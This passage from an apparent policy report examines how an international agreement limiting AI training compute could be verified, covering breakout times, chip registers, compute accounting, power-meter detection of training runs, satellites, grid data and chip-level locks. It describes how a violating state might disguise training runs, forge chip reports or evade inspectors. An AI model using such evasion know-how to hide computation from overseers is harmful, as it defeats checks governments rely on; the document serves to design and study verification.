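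A violator would also need more than one successful run. Developers test ideas in many smaller experiments and discard most of those ideas before they train and refine a large model. How long this takes depends on how good the researchers and their AI assistants are, as well as on chips. Breakout may therefore take much longer than shown in the table above, or less time if someone finds a method that makes the large run unnecessary.

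The parties would also have to decide which dangerous capability to measure. AI might be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon years before it could improve itself without human help, or the reverse. If the agreement covered both capabilities, its breakout time would be the time needed to reach whichever came first.

### Overtaking the frozen frontier

For rival governments, the main danger may be that the other side gets ahead. Breakout would then end when a violator had a better model than anyone still complying. Gan models this as the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader. That time is 12 months at the start of a pause in one illustrative case, and it shrinks as the follower's computing power grows.

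This end point does not require anyone to know where the danger lies, but it gives the two parties different breakout times. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped where they were, China would have to close that gap before it overtook the United States, whereas any secret improvement to the best American model would immediately extend the American lead. To protect both sides equally, the agreement would have to define breakout as gaining a lead of a certain size, and the parties would have to agree on how large a lead is dangerous.

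The length of a prohibited run measures danger less well than either alternative, but it is the only one of the three that inspectors can calculate from things they can count. That was also the reason for measuring uranium gas in Iran. A sensible agreement would probably use run times to plan inspections and set chip limits, and leave C to a political judgment about capabilities and leads.

### A proposal to start from the time

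An essay posted on an online forum in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, takes the Iran deal as its model. Its author argues that negotiators should start by deciding how much warning they need, rather than by choosing a size of training run or a level of capability. They should then set the permitted level so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least that long to get from there to a gravely dangerous system. The author's minimum is two to three years.

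The end point in this proposal is either an AI system that can help someone carry out a biological attack or "full autonomous RSI." RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop even better ones.

The main argument is that progress speeds up near the end, because each new model helps researchers build the next. Getting from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger therefore takes less time than getting from 60 to 80 percent, so a permitted level of 80 percent may be harmless in itself and still leave too little time to catch a violator. In the main scenario of Gan's model, AI advancing at full speed goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. These figures are assumptions, but if they are right, a limit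 at the halfway point could seem cautious and leave only three months to catch a violator.

The essay contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. That is true of quantity, but the enrichment level behaves more like AI. A country that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has already done most of the work of reaching the 90 percent used in weapons, which is why the JCPOA held Iran at 3.67 percent instead of a level closer to 90. The comparison with Iran is therefore stronger than the essay suggests.

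The target of two to three years includes a margin for error. The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, which should be enough for slow institutions to react. If the true time turns out to be a third of the target, aiming for three years still leaves one year, while aiming for one leaves only four months.

The proposal's two main controls are the best permitted model and the number of chips. As a purely illustrative example, the author suggests that permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as permitting only Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The limits would change with events. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge might order everyone to delete the best permitted models and go back to weaker ones. If a rogue developer released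 a model above the permitted level, the authority would reduce the number of chips that anyone could hold.

### Whether the target is workable

It makes sense to start with the breakout time. A negotiator who starts with a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP still has to work out how much time that limit gives, which may be a few hours. Starting with the time makes it obvious that the chips need limits too.

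But the calculation requires an end point, and informed people place it years apart. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts for the automation of AI research that range from 2028 to 2033. Measured from the end of 2026, those forecasts put the end point about one to seven years away, before counting each forecaster's own uncertainty. The author's margin covers an estimate that is three times too long, but the longest of these estimates is about seven times the shortest. The forecasts also assume that companies keep developing AI at full speed, so they would have to be adjusted for a violator that has fewer chips and must work in secret.

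The author thinks that full RSI is one to two years away at the current pace. On that view, the best models of September 2026 already leave less time than the proposal requires. The author's "gut instinct" is that the world should delete at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which goes much further than MIRI's draft.

Deleting the closed models might not add enough time. The author estimates that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Since nobody can take back the open models, deleting every closed model would move the starting point back by six to eight months at most. Added to one or two years, this gives a breakout time of about one and a half to two and two-thirds years, which may still fall short of the two-year minimum. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers who built the deleted models would remember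 how they did it and could rebuild them faster, just as Iran's experience with better centrifuges would have outlasted a return to the old limits. Barnett also points out that nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has destroyed every copy of a model.

The other control is the supply of chips, which inspectors can at least count. For a training run of fixed size, halving the number of chips doubles the time. Research may slow by less. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress, so doubling the breakout time would mean cutting that computing power to a quarter. Extending the breakout time from one year to three would mean cutting the computing power to a ninth. The limit would also have to cover the chips that serve customers, because a government that had decided to break out could switch them to research.

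## Inspecting data centers and finding undeclared ones

A long breakout time helps only if other governments notice the violation soon after it starts. They need to know whether declared data centers are being used as their owners say, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. Inspectors can see the chips at a declared site but must work out how they have been used, whereas the hard part with undeclared chips is finding them.

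Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle handle both tasks without the others:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. devices that record the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical quantities;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with staff;
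6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

The layers overlap on purpose, because a violator will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports but only 30 percent of hidden clusters, a sensible violator would hide a cluster, and the detection rate would be 30 percent. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. MIRI's draft is much more demanding, because it would register clusters of 16 chips.

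### Counting the chips and keeping them in place

Inspection would start with a register in which every owner reports the number, type and location of its AI chips. Inspectors would then visit each site, count the chips and check the identification numbers of a random sample against the register. They could start almost immediately with existing technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, as long as governments let them in.

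A count of chips is accurate only on the day of the visit. To keep it accurate, inspectors would fit seals that show whether anyone has opened a server, point cameras at the chips and watch the exits. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar monitoring under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses the case to introduce a study of 33 arms control treaties. Data centers already have cameras and guards, so the main change would be letting inspectors watch too.

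By this stage inspectors know which chips are at the site and that nobody is taking them elsewhere, but they don't know what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft requires that any chips inspectors cannot check be switched off. This is expensive for the owner, so most verification research is about chips that stay on.

### Recomputing samples of a declared run

Each site's operator would keep a record of every large job, including the code, the data, the resulting model and the copies saved along the way. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would not read them. Inspectors would first receive a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the record. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but changing the record later would produce a different string.

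Inspectors then choose segments of the run at random. For each one, a separate computer starts from the model as it stood at the beginning of the segment, applies the declared code to the declared data, and checks whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy. A fairly small sample goes a long way. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and recomputing always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one in *n* random segments is

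1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the segments are false, recomputing a random sample of 59 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. In practice recomputing is less reliable, because a dishonest operator might fabricate records that pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for fabricated records as one of the unsolved research problems.

Both sides have to trust the computer that does the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, proposes a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. It would take in the operator's files and release only the result of the check. Baker and colleagues would instead have the inspecting side supply and secure the equipment, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the building. The same facility could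 also run tests on the finished model, such as checking it for dangerous abilities. Nobody has yet shown that such a facility could withstand two major intelligence services, each with good reason to break into it.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Recomputing can confirm the work an operator reported, but not that the operator did nothing else. Auditors check for unreported work through compute accounting, which compares the computing a site could have done with the computing its records explain. If the two nearly match, there is no room for a large unreported run.

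The inventory gives the number of chips, and electricity meters show how many hours they were on. Auditors convert the declared work into the same unit:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Take a site that runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. Its records show 10²⁶ operations, and the recomputed samples bear them out. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak. If 40 percent of that is the best anyone could achieve on this kind of work, the records explain

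10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The unexplained remainder of nearly 3 million would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator could therefore have hidden a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, but not a second run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have needed almost every chip for the whole month.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If a skilled operator could have reached 50 percent, the same records would account for only 56 million chip-hours, and the remaining 16 million would be enough for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than training GPT-4 took. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and there is no simple way to deduce it from outside. Auditors who assume a high figure are harder to fool, but they will also suspect honest operators whose software is slow.

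Compute accounting therefore suits a high cap better than a low one. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, auditors could tolerate a gap of a few percent at this site each month, although they would have to track the cumulative gap. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, they would have to account for about 99 percent of the chip time every month. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

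### What network traffic shows

Devices on the network could narrow the gap by recording a random sample of the data passing between servers, which auditors would check against the declared work. Recorders that fit existing equipment can't capture everything that passes between individual chips. Capturing all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware beside the chips.

Inspectors could also limit how fast chips can communicate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers customers' text questions, but the groups could not exchange updates fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. A single group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months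 to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about three weeks to reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Inspectors can check this limit by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. But it would interfere with some permitted uses, such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could weaken it.

### Detecting training from a power meter

A power meter is simpler to install than a network recorder but reveals less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter on a data center's power supply could reveal a large training run at a site whose operator claimed to be serving customers.

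During training, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no shared cycle, because the mix of requests keeps changing. The timing of the training cycle drifts as equipment heats up or slows down, so the team used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can track a faint signal as its frequency changes.

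The power data came from a mathematical model because no measurements from a real facility were available. In each test, either a training run or inference accounted for 90 percent of the site's peak load, with smaller training jobs in the background. When the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96 percent of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An ordinary meter would be enough if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

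The team then tested eight ways of disguising a run. Most made little difference, but the most effective one hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows. Because an inspector can keep watching for longer, a second test combined the evidence from many windows. It flagged 44 percent of these disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. It would have missed nearly all of the remaining 13 percent however long it continued.

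Disguise also made training less efficient. In experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. The most effective disguise added the least compute, 93 percent, which would roughly double the length of a run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then take about 13 hours instead of 7 to do the equivalent of an ordinary 10²⁴ FLOP run. That delay would deter a company more than a government with chips to spare. The experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

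These numbers are promising for such a cheap device, but they need confirmation at a real data center. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and some legitimate work, including large batches of inference, may have a similar rhythm. It also cannot measure the size of a training run, so under an agreement like MIRI's, which allows smaller runs, a permitted run and a prohibited one could look alike. An alarm would be a reason to examine the records, and the time this takes would have to count toward the detection time.

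### How soon the methods would be ready

The available estimates vary widely by method:

| Method | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Under 1 year | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Joint monitoring of data center exits | Under 2 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
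| Tamper-evident seals or packaging | 1 to 5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Soon, with little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Verified rules on data center computing | Not today, but after 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

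Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions. In their scenario, developers can train large models across many sites, methods improve quickly, and the treaty covers even secret military uses. So their five-year estimate is fairly encouraging, but it depends on a serious effort, and early funding was small. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring hardware, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced the next year, for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

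Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips within months. But Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also estimate that precise measurements might require a device for nearly every AI chip, or millions of devices. A timeline of months is plausible for a simple power meter on each building, but seems optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a determined government.

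If an agreement came soon, inspectors would have to rely on counting chips, cameras, interviews and access to the buildings. Those methods can establish where the declared chips are, but they give much weaker evidence of what the chips are computing.

### Accounting for chip production

All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. To find the others, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following the chips rather than searching for suspicious buildings. There are tens of thousands of data centers in the world and few of them contain AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Monitors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. The basic calculation is a subtraction:

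missing chips = chips produced − chips at declared sites − chips verifiably destroyed

For new chips this should work well, because the supply chain is so narrow. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether.

The chips already in use are harder to account for. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used public data from Epoch AI in *How to Catch a GPU* to subtract the chips with known owners from the world total. Of about 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million had Chinese owners, and the other 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

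Most of those chips are presumably in ordinary server rooms. Still, a million chips as fast as an H100 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days if someone put them together, and even a 1 percent error in the worldwide count would be about 200,000 chips. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips. Governments could do much better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and customs declarations, but they would be starting years after the first chips left the factory.

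If the tracking of new chips works, the search for existing chips has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement, because no more chips can reach hidden sites and those already there slowly wear out.

### What satellites can find

Satellites need no permission from the country below. They find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the building gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten assess detection at four sizes:

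| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If nobody hides the site | If someone hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult, because the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's | Very difficult |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign, and the site fits in a 12-meter container | Very difficult |

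The 10-megawatt boundary comes largely from one experiment, in which a program that classified buildings found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they may do better than the table suggests. On the public evidence, satellites can help verify a cap that takes tens of thousands of chips to break, but they would be little help with MIRI's ceiling, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a month.

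### Grid data and random inspections

Electricity use could reveal even small undeclared sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a November study of the American grid, starts with the 16-chip cluster in MIRI's draft. With cooling, such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households and too much for an ordinary home. A site with its own commercial meter would also stand out, because most businesses use much less power at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six drew power as steadily as such a site would.

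Utilities have tracked down hidden electricity use before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Electricity data would not expose a small cluster on the premises of a much larger user. Inspectors would have to visit such places at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites in the United States that use enough electricity to conceal 16 chips. If *k* of them hold part of a secret run, and a visit always finds the chips, the number of visits needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is about

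235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

A larger run needs more sites, so it is easier to find. The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 95 percent chance of finding a site within two years, the time Parshall allows for the run. The last column gives the worst case for the inspectors across several possible site sizes.

| Secret run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Worst case |
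|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety rules, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A program to catch a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be small by comparison. Catching a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder, because two sites would be enough for it and the formula then gives about 90,000 visits a year.

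The detection time is long. With 2,600 visits a year, the chance of finding a site connected to the 10²⁶ run is about 78 percent after the first year and reaches 95 percent only as the run ends. How high the chance needs to be depends on the violator. Parshall notes that a rational one cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a frontier model is nine times the penalty, inspectors can deter the attempt only if they have a better than 90 percent chance of detecting it.

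Parshall's results apply most directly to a government policing companies on its own territory. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust data from the grid, and leaves out electricity generated off the grid. A government breaking the agreement could use its control of the utilities to falsify their records. American inspectors in China, or Chinese inspectors in the United States, would need their own meters at many points on the other country's grid, and each government would probably regard that as a security risk.

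### People who might talk

Secret projects need staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A hidden data center also needs builders, electricians and technicians, and Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site would need about one hands-on repair a year.

Baker and colleagues suggest that employees of AI companies and their suppliers should regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. If everyone goes, the employer cannot tell who reported something. Staff could also read part of what their employer had declared and say whether it was true. Rewards might encourage reporting, as with the roughly $600 million that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded to whistleblowers in 2023.

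Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, although they call the effectiveness of each unclear. Harack and colleagues, in the other main report, consider methods based on personnel less suitable as the main support of an agreement. The more cautious view seems right for a government project, which could use a small, carefully chosen group, leave much of the research to AI systems, and punish anyone who talked. Nobody can predict how long it would take for someone to come forward, so governments cannot rely on this when working out how much time they would have to respond.

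National intelligence agencies can look for violations without waiting for volunteers to come forward. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspectors. In a compute agreement, the agencies would be most useful for checking whether a list of declared sites was complete. They are unlikely to know in detail what every chip in a rival's data centers is doing.

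### Challenge inspections and who would carry them out

Evidence from a satellite, a power meter or an informant has to be followed up with a visit. Some treaties therefore provide for challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to any site it suspects, declared or not. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments have not used this right when the suspected violator had the backing of a great power. A compute agreement would have this problem from the start, because it would mainly concern two great powers.

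Their remedy is to let certain measurements trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, the power meter described above would produce nearly three false alarms a day at every honest site, so the slower test, which combines many windows, would be a more sensible trigger.

Three existing organizations offer different models for an inspectorate:

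| Organization | Main method | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors visit declared nuclear sites, where cameras and seals stay in place between visits | About 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | International inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, with industry taking part | About 100 inspectors |
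| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) | A worldwide network of sensors looks for signs of nuclear explosions | 337 facilities |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organization that would resemble the OPCW as an institution and the CTBTO in its methods. It would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors to follow up anything unusual. The CTBTO's approach transfers least well to AI because a training run emits no signal that distant instruments can detect. Declared data centers are more like the sites the IAEA visits, where inspectors keep track of something they can count.

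They propose a treaty with many members, but the two-country treaties they studied relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, as at Votkinsk. An agreement that began with the United States and China would probably do the same. Baker and colleagues add that a neutral body may be easier for the inspected country to trust, but would take longer to set up and have no intelligence service of its own.

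Any of these bodies would struggle to hire inspectors. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect AI to change enough every 6 to 24 months that an inspectorate would have to revise its methods continuously. The OPCW, by contrast, still works largely from procedures written in 1997.

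## Building the limit into the chips

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a chip keeps no physical trace showing whether its calculations were permitted or prohibited. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on operators' records. That dependence could be reduced by a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function in or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how the owner uses the chip.

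Mechanisms that only report can shorten detection time, but they do not slow the violator. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about seven hours, so even an hourly report would leave other governments about six hours to act. Mechanisms that stop or slow a chip whose owner lacks permission could lengthen breakout time, because the violator would first have to defeat them.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

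A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the time *t* for the round trip. The chip can then be no farther away than

signal speed × *t* ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds is normally within 200 kilometers of it. Using servers in several places narrows the area further. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make the answer arrive early. The check can therefore prove to whoever runs the servers that a chip is near one of them, but not that it is far away.

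Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart, and the check doesn't show who is using the chip. A state that holds the chip could also try to extract its private key and use it to answer location checks from the permitted place while the chip runs elsewhere. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, protecting this key is the main security problem.

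Under a compute agreement, location checks would mostly help keep the inventory accurate between visits. A chip that someone had moved across the country would respond late or not at all. But broken chips also stop responding, so inspectors would still have to see them to confirm that they hadn't been moved. If 5 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s failed each year, 5,000 would stop responding, and 5,000 working H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

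### Signed reports and metering

A chip can also sign reports about itself, which engineers call attestation. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the result. The recipient compares the fingerprint with the approved version and checks the key against the manufacturer's list. This proves that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but only to someone who trusts the manufacturer. Anyone with a copy of the key could forge a report with a valid signature. China could argue that an American manufacturer had kept copies of the keys, and the United States could argue that the Chinese owner had extracted a key and used it to forge reports.

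Approved firmware could then meter the chip's operations. The meter has to assign operations to particular models, because a total count would not distinguish training a forbidden model from serving customers. In either case, 100,000 H100s do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests metering training compute with signed receipts. Each chip attaches a receipt to every intermediate result it passes on, recording how much computation went into it. Other devices add up the receipts, without counting the same work twice, and trace them back to the untrained model. The final receipt might show only that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which keeps the exact figure and the training method secret. Metering would also make compute accounting more precise, because auditors would no longer have to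 guess a site's utilization.

An owner could try to cheat by disguising the results of earlier computation as ordinary training data, so that the operations used to produce them are not counted in the total. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem that is probably solvable.

### Licenses that run out

An expiring license prevents use beyond a set limit instead of reporting it. The authority that runs the agreement signs a license for a fixed amount of computation on one particular chip. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops or slows down at zero. The owner can carry a new license into the building as a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. Counting operations is safer than counting days, because an owner who controls a chip's power supply might interfere with its clock.

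If the lock has worked, the authority then knows that each chip has done no more than its licenses allowed. A state that holds the chip could try to reset the counter, replace the firmware or make the chip accept someone else's signature.

Even if the lock on the chips can't be broken, a violator can still use whatever remains on its current licenses. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips that would need new firmware every three months to keep running. If 100,000 H100s had just received licenses for three months of work, their owner could expel the inspectors and still perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times MIRI's ceiling for new training. To keep a cluster of that size below the ceiling, each license would have to run out within seven hours.

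Limiting how many chips can work together avoids this problem. Each chip in a "fixed set" stores a list of the chips it can exchange data with at full speed, and its connections to all others are slow. This would assure monitors that only chips in the same set could train a model together efficiently, as would limits that inspectors could impose on a data center's network. Chips are harder for an owner to alter than cables, but the owner could still try to tamper with the list.

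The table shows the largest run that a group of H100s could complete on fresh licenses, at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Length of license | 32 chips | 128 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 1.0 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

With three-month licenses, groups of 128 chips would stay under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not under its 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training. Groups of 32 would roughly meet both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing licenses and fixed sets alongside more ambitious designs, but judging from the table, licenses and fixed sets seem much more useful together for large clusters.

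### How much time a lock would buy

Once the remaining licenses are used up, a violator has to unlock the chips. How long this takes depends mostly on whether breaking one lock helps with the next.

Suppose it does not, and technicians must work on each chip separately. They unlock *k* chips per second and put each one to work at once. If *p* is a chip's peak speed and *u* is utilization, as in the breakout formula, the time to complete a run of C operations is

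T = √(2C ÷ (*k* × *p* × *u*))

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 76 days at 10 chips a day, 24 days at 100 a day, and about eight days at 1,000 a day. All of these are far longer than seven hours, although a government might consider even 76 days too short.

If the violator instead finds one flaw that opens every chip, the time falls back to about seven hours. A government that found such a flaw would have a strong reason to keep it secret, so its rivals could never be sure that the locks worked. It could also practice in advance on chips it had reported as broken. A cautious planner would therefore count on extra time from the locks only if experts from both sides had spent years trying to break them, and even then would count on only part of it.

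Reports are more useful if the chips also have locks. If the chips normally report every day, other governments could notice when the first ones stop reporting, while the violator is still unlocking the rest.

### FlexHEG

Petrie and colleagues propose combining these functions in one device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler processor. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor," which could sign receipts, encrypt results and check them against rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses, so a violator would lose a chip with each failed attempt to unlock one.

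The owner could use a FlexHEG only to prove claims to others. Alternatively, the firmware could enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above a threshold unless several governments had signed their approval. Because the rules are in software, the parties could lower a compute cap without replacing hardware.

Such a chip cannot detect, for example, whether someone using an AI model to look for flaws in a computer system means to repair them or exploit them. A compute cap avoids this problem because it depends only on the amount of computation.

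David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is infeasible for at least the first versions, partly because it would require nearly flawless software and enclosures. They expect inspectors would still have to visit the chips, which requires a register of who owns them and where they are.

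A country that manufactures chips could also leave the system by making new ones without the module. The locks would delay it only until it had made enough new chips.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The mechanisms that report are much closer to use than those that prevent:

| Mechanism | Function | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Reports | Available through software |
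| Signed reports on identity and firmware | Reports | Available on recent Nvidia chips |
| Metering of operations | Reports | Needs research and development |
| Licenses that the chip enforces | Prevents | Needs research and development |
| Limits on linking chips | Prevents | Possible now through network equipment, with inspectors on site |
| FlexHEG | Either | Needs research and development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that most of the feasible mechanisms provide monitoring or administrative enforcement, but the ones a treaty needs most, including metering and hardware off-switches, are still in development.

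The main system in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that helps owners track their chips and verify their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and signal delays. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in the world. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and a well-resourced adversary could still fake a location.

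Estimates of how long FlexHEG would take to develop vary with what the device has to withstand. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an estimate of around 18 months of concerted work for compelling prototypes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues say that very strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years.

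### Chips already in use

New designs would not limit the chips that already exist, and there seems to be no published estimate of how long replacing those would take. Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year allows a rough estimate. About 60 percent of today's capacity is less than a year old, so factories producing at the same rate could replace all of today's capacity in about 20 months. Allowing two years to design and test a secure chip brings the total to between three and four years. This is probably too short, because it assumes that every manufacturer switches at once and that owners give up their old chips.

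If growth continued instead, chips made before the switch would account for only about 6 percent of the world's capacity three years later. But there would still be enough old chips for thousands of forbidden runs at MIRI's ceiling. Owners would have to destroy them, switch them off or keep them where inspectors could watch them. A compute agreement that also limited the production of new chips would slow the replacement of old ones.

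Several kinds of chip are likely to fall outside any system based on recent Nvidia hardware. Older and general-purpose chips often lack the necessary security features. Koopmanschap and Barten think that devices outside the chip might cover these, but call this an open question. Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's would need their own mechanisms, which the United States could obtain only through an agreement. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would also need their own mechanisms, and China would probably not accept a system that excluded those chips.

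### Location checks in Congress

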